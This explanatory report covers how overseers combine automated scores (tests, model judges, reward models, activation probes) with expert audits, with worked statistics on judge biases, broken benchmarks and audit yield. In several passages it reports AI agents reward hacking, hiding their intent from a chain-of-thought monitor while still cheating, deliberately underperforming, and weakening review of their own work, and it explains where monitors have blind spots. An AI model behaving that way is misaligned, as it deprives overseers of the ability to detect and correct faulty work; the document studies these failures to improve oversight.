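# Combining automated scores with expert audits in the oversight of AI systems

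## What are proxy signals and expert audits, and how do they fit together?

People who oversee AI systems often combine cheap automated scores with expensive human checks. A proxy signal, or score, is an automated measure that stands in for an expert's judgement of an output. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a piece of code, or the full transcript of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. An audit is a slow, careful check of one output, usually by an expert. Overseers score every output, audit a small share of them, and use the audits to learn how far they can trust the scores.

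The arrangement exists because AI systems produce more than experts can read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague traditionally reviews before they go in) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became less detailed, as reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21% while silent approvals stayed at around half.

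This is only one company, and an unusually keen adopter of AI. Its engineers did not have to undo merged changes more often than before, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organisations, and a dispute about how to respond. Some engineers want a human accountable at every step of review, while the company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code at all. Combining automated scores with expert audits falls between these two positions.

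### Kinds of proxy signal

A verifier is an automatic pass-or-fail check. The usual example is a set of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests are fast and repeatable, but they miss any mistake that the chosen inputs don't expose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports 2,821 cases in which a model's program passed the test suite in use but failed a stricter one. A case-by-case check confirmed that 1,342 of these programs, about 48%, were wrong. Disagreements between the suites can also come from a defective test in the stricter suite, an input that breaks the task's own rules, or a timeout, so failing the stricter suite did not prove that a program was wrong.

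A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "suspect" and "harmless". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step.

A model judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of model judges. They distinguished judges that pick the better of two answers, judges that grade a single answer, and judges that grade with a reference solution. Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. However, judging which chatbot answer people prefer is easier than judging whether a long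 piece of agent work contains a hidden fault. One reason, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), is that an ordinary model judge works only from the text its operators supply. If an agent's transcript records that a file was saved, the judge cannot open the file to check. Developers have therefore begun to build judges that run code, search for documents or inspect the agent's workspace before giving a verdict.

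A reward model is trained on human preferences to give each output a score. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a small reward model that scores AI tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. The procedure that produces these scores limits how they can be used.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers of reward models mostly collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

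$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r(x,A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Training then applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator picked A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator picked B. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all the pairs, and the choices to which the model gave a low probability have the largest effect on its scores.

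If we add 10 to both scores, A has 12 and B has 11, but the difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73%. Training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), using such scores for safety decisions therefore requires a further calibration step that converts them into probabilities.

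*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists assumptions behind the formula and says they are often violated in practice. A single number must capture everything people care about in an answer. Preferences must be consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It must also not matter which annotator chose. Even if these assumptions held, the reward model would learn only what annotators preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

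### Audits and the errors they measure

An auditor of a coding transcript might rerun the tests that the agent reported as passing, open the files it claimed to have changed, and read its reasoning between actions. The auditor's verdict, good or bad, is the audit label. Treating this label as the truth is a convention, but it is necessary for now because counting a score's errors requires something to compare the score against. Auditors also make mistakes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) observes that an audit of past records works only if the procedure can identify what actually happened.

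The auditor can also be automated. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses a stronger automatic verifier to check up to a third of the outputs that a weaker verifier has passed. This lets researchers run far more audits than they could pay experts for, but the results may not fully carry over to human auditors, who are slower and less consistent.

Once experts have labeled a sample of outputs as good or bad, two numbers describe how well a score flags the bad ones. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Suppose experts audit 500 outputs drawn at random and find 40 bad and 460 good, and the score had flagged 30 of the bad ones and 23 of the good ones. The detection rate is 30/40, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 23/460, or 5%. The share of flags that are wrong is 23/53, or 43%, and is easily confused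 with the false alarm rate.

Most scores are numbers on a scale, and the overseer chooses the threshold for flagging a case. A threshold that flags more cases raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### One process from start to finish

A company that runs coding agents might use a model judge to score every transcript and software to flag those whose scores cross a threshold. Some of the flagged transcripts then go to experts, a step called escalation. A careful company also has its experts audit a few randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, because auditing flagged work can reveal false alarms but not accepted errors, which are bad outputs that the automated check let through.

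The company then compares the audit labels with the scores and corrects what it can. It might move the threshold, rewrite the judge's instructions, or keep the judge as it is and adjust the statistics computed from its scores. The research lab Transluce rewrote the judge's instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Its researchers ran draft instructions on 100 randomly chosen coding sessions, read the cases that the judge had marked severe, and revised the draft. After several rounds, they added a second model, which had to make the best case that the bad behaviour was absent before confirming or overturning a severe verdict. They then read the disagreements between the two models and revised again. People read only a small part of the 8,600 sessions in the study.

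Finally, someone has to undo the agent's changes, restrict its permissions, or stop it. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which aims to prevent a failure, from oversight, which often detects and repairs one afterwards. A company that reads last month's transcripts is doing oversight, however good its scores are.

OpenAI describes a monitoring process fast enough to interrupt a model while it is working. Classifiers pass possible problems to a series of more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.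 The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so it is cheap only compared with paying for experts' time. OpenAI describes human involvement only after an alert and does not mention audits of unflagged activity. Without those audits, it would have little way to tell how much the classifiers miss.

### Three jobs for a score

The most familiar job is to find bad outputs, so that someone can deal with each of them. A score can also serve to estimate how common bad outputs are. Transluce wanted such a figure, and reported severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the review of its own work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. (One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, so the figure depends heavily on whose sessions are in the collection.)

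The third use of proxy signals is as the reward in training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats over many batches of prompts.

A score that does one of these jobs well may do another poorly. For example, if a large batch contains 100 bad outputs, a score that misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 50 good ones still gets the count right, because it flags 100 outputs in total. But it is mediocre at finding bad outputs, since it misses half of them and half of its flags are wrong.

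Reward models can fail in a different way, by scoring answers to different prompts on inconsistent scales. Suppose the good answer to one prompt scores 5 and the bad one 3, while the good answer to another prompt scores 1 and the bad one −1. The model has ranked both pairs correctly, so its Bradley–Terry penalty is low. But no single threshold separates the good answers from the bad ones, because any threshold high enough to flag the bad answer that scored 3 also flags the good answer that scored 1. The same defect can be harmless in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common method that takes each answer's score and subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. In the example, both good answers then score +2 and both bad ones −2.

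Training brings a different danger because the policy changes in response to the score. The policy may learn to raise its score by producing errors that the scorer accepts instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a version of this at OpenAI. A monitor that read an agent's written reasoning detected exploits effectively. When OpenAI's researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, moderate training produced better agents, but after too much training the agents hid their intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

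### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month, and 1,000 of them contain a serious fault. An automated score flags 80% of the faulty transcripts and 5% of the good ones. The company's experts have time to audit 1,000 transcripts a month, which would be enough to read every faulty one if they knew which ones were faulty.

The two error rates are realistic, though they may slightly overstate the score's accuracy. They follow the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand, and METR tested model judges against their labels. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best judges caught 80% to 90% of the runs in which an agent had cheated or deliberately underperformed. Many of the bad runs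 came from agents instructed to misbehave, and METR warns that these were often obvious, so a judge may do worse on subtler faults.

The 1% rate of bad runs is more of a guess. METR sought out bad runs for its collection, so their frequency there doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. Transluce's figures of just under 2% for each of two severe behaviours at least suggest the order of magnitude. The company in the example wouldn't know the rate either. It can see which transcripts are flagged, but it learns whether a transcript is actually bad only for the thousand its experts read.

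## How often are automated scores wrong when nobody is gaming them?

Automated scores are sometimes wrong even when no model has learned to exploit them. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides these mistakes into errors and biases. An error occurs when a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell which answer is better, as when it accepts 7 as the square root of 36. A bias occurs when a feature irrelevant to the task decides the verdict, as when a judge accepts "0.11 is greater than 0.9" because the answer cites an invented textbook. A more capable judge should make fewer errors, but even a very capable one can be biased, and a bias pushes its verdicts in the same direction each time.

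### Reward models and model judges

Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models and eleven model judges on pairs of answers that human annotators had ranked. The reward models picked the annotators' choice in 79% to 83% of pairs. Seven general-purpose models given a judging prompt did so in 69% to 84%. Some of the disagreements presumably reflect annotators' mistakes or differences in taste rather than scoring errors.

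The error rate also depends heavily on the test. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ran it on four public benchmarks where random guessing would match the reference label on 50% of pairs. The reward model matched it on 89% of pairs in RewardBench, 72% in RMB, 67% in RM-Bench and 61% in JudgeBench, which consists of hard cases with an unambiguous right answer.

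To measure bias separately, the same researchers built JudgeBiasBench, which adds irrelevant features to pairs of answers in whichever way favours the worse one. For seven of its twelve biases, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and toning it down in the better one. These features were extra length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery, a cheerful tone and needless detail. For three other biases, the researchers left the text of the answers unchanged. They either added a remark that most people preferred the worse answer, inserted a phrase between the two that made the second look like a considered correction, or put the worse answer first. For the last two, the better answer opened with a statement of the writer's gender or race. A stronger model then checked the pairs whose text had changed and discarded those in which the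 better answer no longer seemed better. No person repeated this check, so a few of the verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible.

The bias rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the injection. If a judge ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and 80 of those 800 verdicts flip, its bias rate is 10%. The other 200 pairs are excluded because the judge got them wrong before the injection.

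General-purpose judges had bias rates from 10.2% to 35.2%, and reward models from 11.4% to 26.6%. The reward models were tested on only nine of the biases, because a reward model scores each answer alone and is not given the order of the answers or a remark about the pair. Four models that their developers had trained specifically for judging did worst, at 23.9% to 42.4%, though their small size may explain some of this. The table shows six of the scorers, with the last column calculated from the paper's counts of changed verdicts.

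| Scorer | Type | Accuracy before injection | Bias rate | Accuracy after injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted judge | 83.9% | 10.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted judge | 75.8% | 22.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | prompted judge | 69.1% | 35.2% | 47.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 68.9% |
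| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | reward model | 79.3% | 26.6% | 64.0% |

The bias rate on its own makes the best scorers look worse than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts after the injection, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right, so its accuracy fell by only two points. Much of its 10% bias rate looks like instability in close cases, where almost any rewording could change the verdict. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained only 118, which is clearly bias. The benchmark also always adds the irrelevant feature to the worse answer. In ordinary use, the better answer will often be the longer or better-formatted one, and then the bias doesn't harm the ranking.

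Accuracy on ordinary pairs still doesn't predict a scorer's biases well. The first two reward models in the table were equally accurate before the injection and almost 13 points apart after it. An average over the biases can also obscure large differences between them. One reward model reversed a middling 25% of its correct verdicts overall, but 55% when the better answer began by stating the writer's race.

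Many of these scorers are old, and newer judges have lost some biases but kept others. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on pairs of answers in which the wrong one had invented citations and scholarly jargon and the right one was plain. It chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, and a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, did so only 51.0% of the time. Assertive wording (99.0% correct) and professional formatting (97.6%) hardly affected Opus 4.6. Yin and colleagues didn't report accuracy on the same questions without the citations, so the models may have got some of them wrong anyway.

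Taken with the results for Opus 4.6, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) suggests that formatting mostly decides comparisons between answers that are already close in quality. The paper gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, a tiny sample, four of the judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

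The two studies seem to disagree about whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. Soumik found almost no preference for the first answer and called position bias negligible. In tests by Yin and colleagues, however, Opus 4.6 gave a different verdict on 12.6% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Soumik's position test used two identical answers and allowed a tie, so the judge could easily avoid choosing between them. Order can still change the choice between two different answers of similar quality, so running each comparison in both orders remains worthwhile.

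### What debiasing recovers and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a warning in the judge's instructions. When Yin and colleagues warned Opus 4.6 about authority cues, its accuracy on the pairs with invented citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6%. Having each judge criticise its first verdict and then decide again improved results for 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on invented citations only to 84.4%. Typically, the judge's critique identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still described the verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

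Both remedies involved naming the bias in advance, which an overseer often can't do. When the self-criticism instruction mentioned only "any systematic bias", Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% on the same pairs, barely above its starting score. For several other biases, the general wording worked about as well as the specific wording.

Zhou and colleagues instead retrained the scorers on examples in which worse answers carried the irrelevant features. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the bias rate of their Llama 3.1 8B reward model from 31.2% to 9.3%, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 79.8% to 77.2%. The retrained model was more accurate on the injected pairs, at 83.7%, whereas a scorer that ignored the features would do about equally well with and without them. The benchmark's filter kept only rewritten pairs that a strong model could still rank, which may account for some of the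 difference. But the model probably also learned to count the features against an answer, since in its training examples they so often appeared in the worse one. If so, the retraining partly replaced one bias with its opposite, and such a reward model might mark down a good answer for citing its sources.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a different problem with strictly instructing a judge to ignore presentation. The judge loses resolution, meaning it can no longer tell apart outputs that differ in quality. The first test used pairs with the same content, except that one version displayed source labels and evidence blocks. With a plain instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated version 85.8% of the time on one question set. Stricter instructions suppressed this preference, and the judges correctly returned ties.

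The problem appeared in a second set of 100 pairs, where both answers reached the right conclusion but the decorated one left out or weakened a necessary step in the argument. Two annotators independently agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the plain answer every time under the plain instruction. When told to put correctness first, it chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, which Zhao and colleagues intended as a stress test and don't recommend, GPT-5.5's preference for the plain answer fell from 100% to 2%. When one conclusion was wrong, the judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time, so a developer who tested only such cases would have missed the problem.

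Zhao and colleagues got the judge to tell the answers apart again by calling it twice. The first call reduces each answer to a record of its conclusion, supporting steps and any gaps, and leaves out the citation display. The second compares the records. With this method, the commercial judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at five to six times the price of a single call. Some of the judging happens in the first call, because it notes missing support.

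The loss of resolution is serious for an overseer because auditors most need help finding subtle faults. Obviously wrong results are easy to catch by other means, but a case where an agent skips a check and still reaches the right result is like the second set of pairs.

### Tests that reject correct work

Citations and bullet points don't affect the result of a test suite, but the tests can check for things that the task didn't specify. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, shows how often this happens. A model is given the report and the code, and its fix must pass tests that the model hasn't seen. Three expert engineers reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024.

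OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", so any fix that gave the function another name failed before the test checked its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

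The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, which is about 16% of the full 500, but it did not examine the other 362. The sample was suited to finding false alarms and provides little evidence about accepted errors, since problems with tests that are too easy to pass would seldom have been included.

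Some passes were also suspect because the model may have relied on memory from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required and that a later version of the software had introduced. It had evidently seen the software's release notes in training, so its pass reflected memory at least as much as skill.

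OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 public problems as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 problems, and their reviews led to a count of 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 problems as closely, so the estimate leaves out any broken ones the filter missed.

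This audit did find tests that were too lenient. In 9.4% of the set, the engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common issue. The figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. The pass rates also suggest some leniency. The best models had passed 80.3% of the problems, so if 30% of them are broken, at least a tenth of the set must be both broken and passed.

A verifier can therefore both reject good work and accept bad work. Experts waste time on good work that overly strict tests reject, but when they inspect it they can at least see the defect in the test. When lenient tests accept bad work, nobody has a reason to inspect it.

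### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Developers usually summarise all this in one number, the share of outputs on which the score and the human label agree. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, whose main result limits how many human labels a judge can save, also show how little that number guarantees. Call the agreement rate r. The remaining outputs, a share of 1 − r, are of two kinds: accepted errors (a share a of all outputs) and good outputs that the score rejects (a share f). The bias is the share of outputs that the score calls good minus the share that really are good. Accepted errors raise it and wrongly rejected outputs lower it, so

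$$1 - r = a + f, \qquad \text{bias} = a - f.$$

The bias is zero if wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs are equally common. If every mistake is a wrongly accepted output, the bias is 1 − r, and if every mistake is a wrongly rejected one, it is −(1 − r). A judge with 90% agreement (r = 0.9) may therefore rate 80% of a model's outputs as good when the true figure is as low as 70% or as high as 90%.

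Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the judge's bias can differ from one model to the next. With 90% agreement on both models, the judge might overrate one by 10 points and underrate the other by 10, so the order is guaranteed to be right only if the true gap is more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by two or three points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, a reliable ranking would need agreement above 99% for every model.

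These are worst cases, but a judge that is less accurate than the models it grades can come close to them. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 more, while model B answers those 80 correctly and 15 more. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches its own, so A gets credit for the 80 questions and for the 15 on which it makes the same mistake as the judge, for a score of 95. B shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes and gets no credit for the 15 questions that it got right and the judge got wrong, so it scores 85. The judge therefore ranks A above B, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 95.

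Dorner and colleagues illustrate this with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They took Claude Sonnet's answers and simulated a series of better models by correcting more and more of its mistakes. When they graded all of them against GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, the ranking was badly distorted. In a second test, they graded only real models, the ten best on a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024, against answers from Llama 3 70B (79% accurate). The resulting order was far from the true one, though not fully reversed.

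A trivial choice in the judge's prompt can also cause a bias this large. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether 200 answers to questions about videos were acceptable. The human consensus (two annotators, with a language model breaking ties) accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples. When two were "accept" and two were "reject", one version of the judge accepted 40 bad answers and rejected 42 good ones. It agreed with the consensus on only 59% of the answers, but its estimate of the acceptance rate was one point off. With three "accept" examples and one "reject", the same version accepted 66 bad answers and rejected 7 good ones. Agreement rose to 63.5%, but the estimate was 29.5 points too high.

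Anyone choosing between the two prompts by agreement would have picked the second, even though it catches 24% of the bad answers and the first catches 54%. This judge was weak under either prompt, and the two sets of examples also differed slightly in the kinds of question they covered. But few people would think to check the balance of "accept" and "reject" examples.

Agreement is least informative when bad outputs are rare, as they are for the company whose agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month, 1,000 of them faulty. Its score misses 200 faulty transcripts and wrongly flags 4,950 good ones. It therefore agrees with the truth on 94.9% of transcripts, while a program that never flagged anything would agree on 99%.

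### Random errors and concentrated ones

Even the detection rate and the false alarm rate don't show whether a score's misses are scattered or all of one kind, which matters a great deal when experts work from its flags. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of misses that are all of one kind. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question. In fact, one of them gave a price range. A model judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, because the reply was fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge also saw the passages, it caught the mistake.

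Giving a judge the source text can improve its accuracy more than switching to a better judge. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on a collection of statements with known errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of good statements left unflagged, and is 0.5 for guessing. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In a related test, the most relevant 11% of the text was enough to catch 98% of the errors found with the full text. But someone has to know which material is missing, and a plausible substitute can do harm. In a test on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article undid most of the improvement that the article had brought.

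Suppose the score's 200 misses are random rather than the result of such a blind spot, and an agent picks up a new bad habit that spoils five transcripts. The chance that the score misses all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. It will almost certainly flag at least one, and an expert who audits that transcript can look for the others. Running the judge a second time would also help, since a fresh set of random misses would leave only about 40 of the 200 undetected.

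Suppose that all 200 missed transcripts contain the same fault, such as a false claim about a file that the judge can't open. The overall detection rate is still 80%, but the rate for this fault is zero, however many transcripts contain it. Running the judge again would miss the same 200. If the company trained its agents on the score, the reward would not discourage the fault. Auditors would find it only if they checked unflagged transcripts and opened the file.

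## How many more bad outputs do auditors find with a score to guide them?

The company that produces 100,000 transcripts a month has time to audit 1,000 of them. If its experts pick those at random, they should find about 10 faulty transcripts, because 1% of all the transcripts are faulty. The score flags 5,750 transcripts, of which 800 (about 14%) are faulty and 4,950 are good. Experts who pick their 1,000 at random from the flagged transcripts should therefore find about 139 faulty ones, or about 14 times as many.

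The experts still spend 861 of their 1,000 audits on good transcripts. The score also missed 200 faulty transcripts, which are among the 94,250 it didn't flag. An expert would have to read about 470 of those to find a faulty one.

Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the precision. If p is the base rate (the share of all outputs that are bad), d the detection rate and α the false alarm rate, then

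$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,\alpha}, \qquad \text{audits per fault found} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)\,\alpha}{p\,d}.$$

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the second expression for experts who check AI-written solutions to scientific problems. In the example, it comes to 7.2 audits per fault, compared with 100 for random audits.

### Why rare faults keep precision low

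All false alarms come from good transcripts, whose number hardly changes as faults get rarer. If only 0.1% of the transcripts were faulty, the score would flag 80 faulty ones instead of 800, but false alarms would rise slightly from 4,950 to 4,995, so precision would fall to 1.6%. The table shows how many faults 1,000 audits would find at other base rates, for a score that catches 80% of faults.

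| Share of transcripts that are faulty | Random audits | Audits of flags, 5% false alarms | Audits of flags, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 16 | 74 |
| 1% | 10 | 139 | 447 |
| 10% | 100 | 640 | 899 |
| 50% | 500 | 941 | 988 |

Compared with random audits, the score helps most when faults are rare. The gain approaches d/α, which is 16 for the company's score, as the base rate falls towards zero. When half the transcripts are faulty, the same score less than doubles the number auditors find.

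When faults are rare, lowering the false alarm rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. If the company's score flagged every fault but kept its 5% false alarm rate, auditors would find 168 faults in 1,000 audits instead of 139. If the detection rate stayed the same but the false alarm rate fell to 1%, they would find 447.

The last row of the table also shows why a score can do well on a test set but poorly in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more bad cases than real traffic does, so the precision measured on them doesn't carry over. If half the outputs in a test set were faulty, the company's score would have a precision of 94% on it.

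### Matching the threshold to the auditors' time

A stricter threshold can be worthwhile because it reduces false alarms, though it also misses more cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best model judge 55%.

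If the company's score could be set to catch 43% of faults at 1% false alarms, it would flag 430 faulty transcripts and 990 good ones. A thousand audits of those flags would find about 303 faults, more than twice as many as before, even though the detection rate would fall by almost half. With time for 5,750 audits, the company would do better with the old threshold, because it would find 800 faults. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends basing the acceptable false alarm rate on the reviewers' capacity. An overseer can then set the threshold using only the scores of harmless traffic, without knowing how common misuse is.

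Some scores don't allow a threshold to be set that finely. Suppose a judge grades suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of good transcripts. Even the strictest threshold then produces 2,970 false alarms a month, and auditors can't use the grade to choose among the flagged transcripts because all of them got a 10.

The auditors' workload also depends on how much they have to read for each flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe on individual tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses a program or service, to catch those that leaked information. The probe's error rates were close to those in the company example. At one threshold, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak anything, and 24% of its flags were real leaks. Because an episode contains many calls, 59% of episodes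 received at least one flag. A reviewer who checks single calls could cope with that many flags, but one who has to read every flagged episode in full would read more than half of the episodes.

### The ceiling, and checks in series

The score flags only 800 of the 1,000 faults, so audits of flagged outputs can't find more than that, however many experts the company hires. After 5,750 audits the experts have read every flagged output, and they can find more faults only by auditing unflagged outputs.

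Adding a second automated check to sort the flags before they reach an expert lowers this ceiling further, because the second check can wrongly dismiss a real fault but can't recover one the first check missed. Experts with little time may still find many more faults this way. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses such a pair of checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who had to approve every action stopped paying attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower stage that reasons about the action runs only when the first has flagged it. Both stages are models, so this example involves no human audit.

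gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's test results. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the two stages together had one of 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage thus cleared about one in nine of the bad actions that the first stage had caught.

If the company's score had these error rates, the first stage alone would flag 934 faulty transcripts and 8,415 good ones, and 1,000 audits of flagged transcripts would find about 100 faults. Both stages together would flag 830 faulty transcripts and 396 good ones, and 1,000 audits would find about 677 faults. Adding the second stage flags 104 fewer faulty transcripts, but auditors find almost seven times as many faults. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases and applies to single actions, so the figures would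 differ for whole transcripts, but the gain is too large to depend on their exact values.

McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with a model judge in another way. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activity that the model produces anyway, and they estimated that it uses about a millionth of the compute a model judge does. They sent the judge only the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two scores for those. With the same amount of compute, the pair did better than either alone, even when the judge was weaker than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

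A language model labelled the conversations in the test sets, and people checked a sample of the labels. Half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score lies roughly on the border between high-stakes and other conversations, where a second opinion is most useful. If only 1% of transcripts are faulty, the median transcript is almost certainly good. A company that copied the method would have to send the judge the cases near its own threshold rather than those near the median.

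A second check works better when it has an easier question to answer. Nie and colleagues studied mathematical problems where valid solutions are rare and experts want to see all of them, so a false alarm is an invalid solution that reaches an expert. One model call searched each part of a solution for possible errors, and another judged whether each proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. For comparison, the researchers had the same model judge each whole solution 16 times and counted the votes, but extra votes soon stopped helping. When each method could reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, the two-step check reduced the number of invalid solutions sent to experts by 46% on average, and by 57% after the researchers trained the second step.

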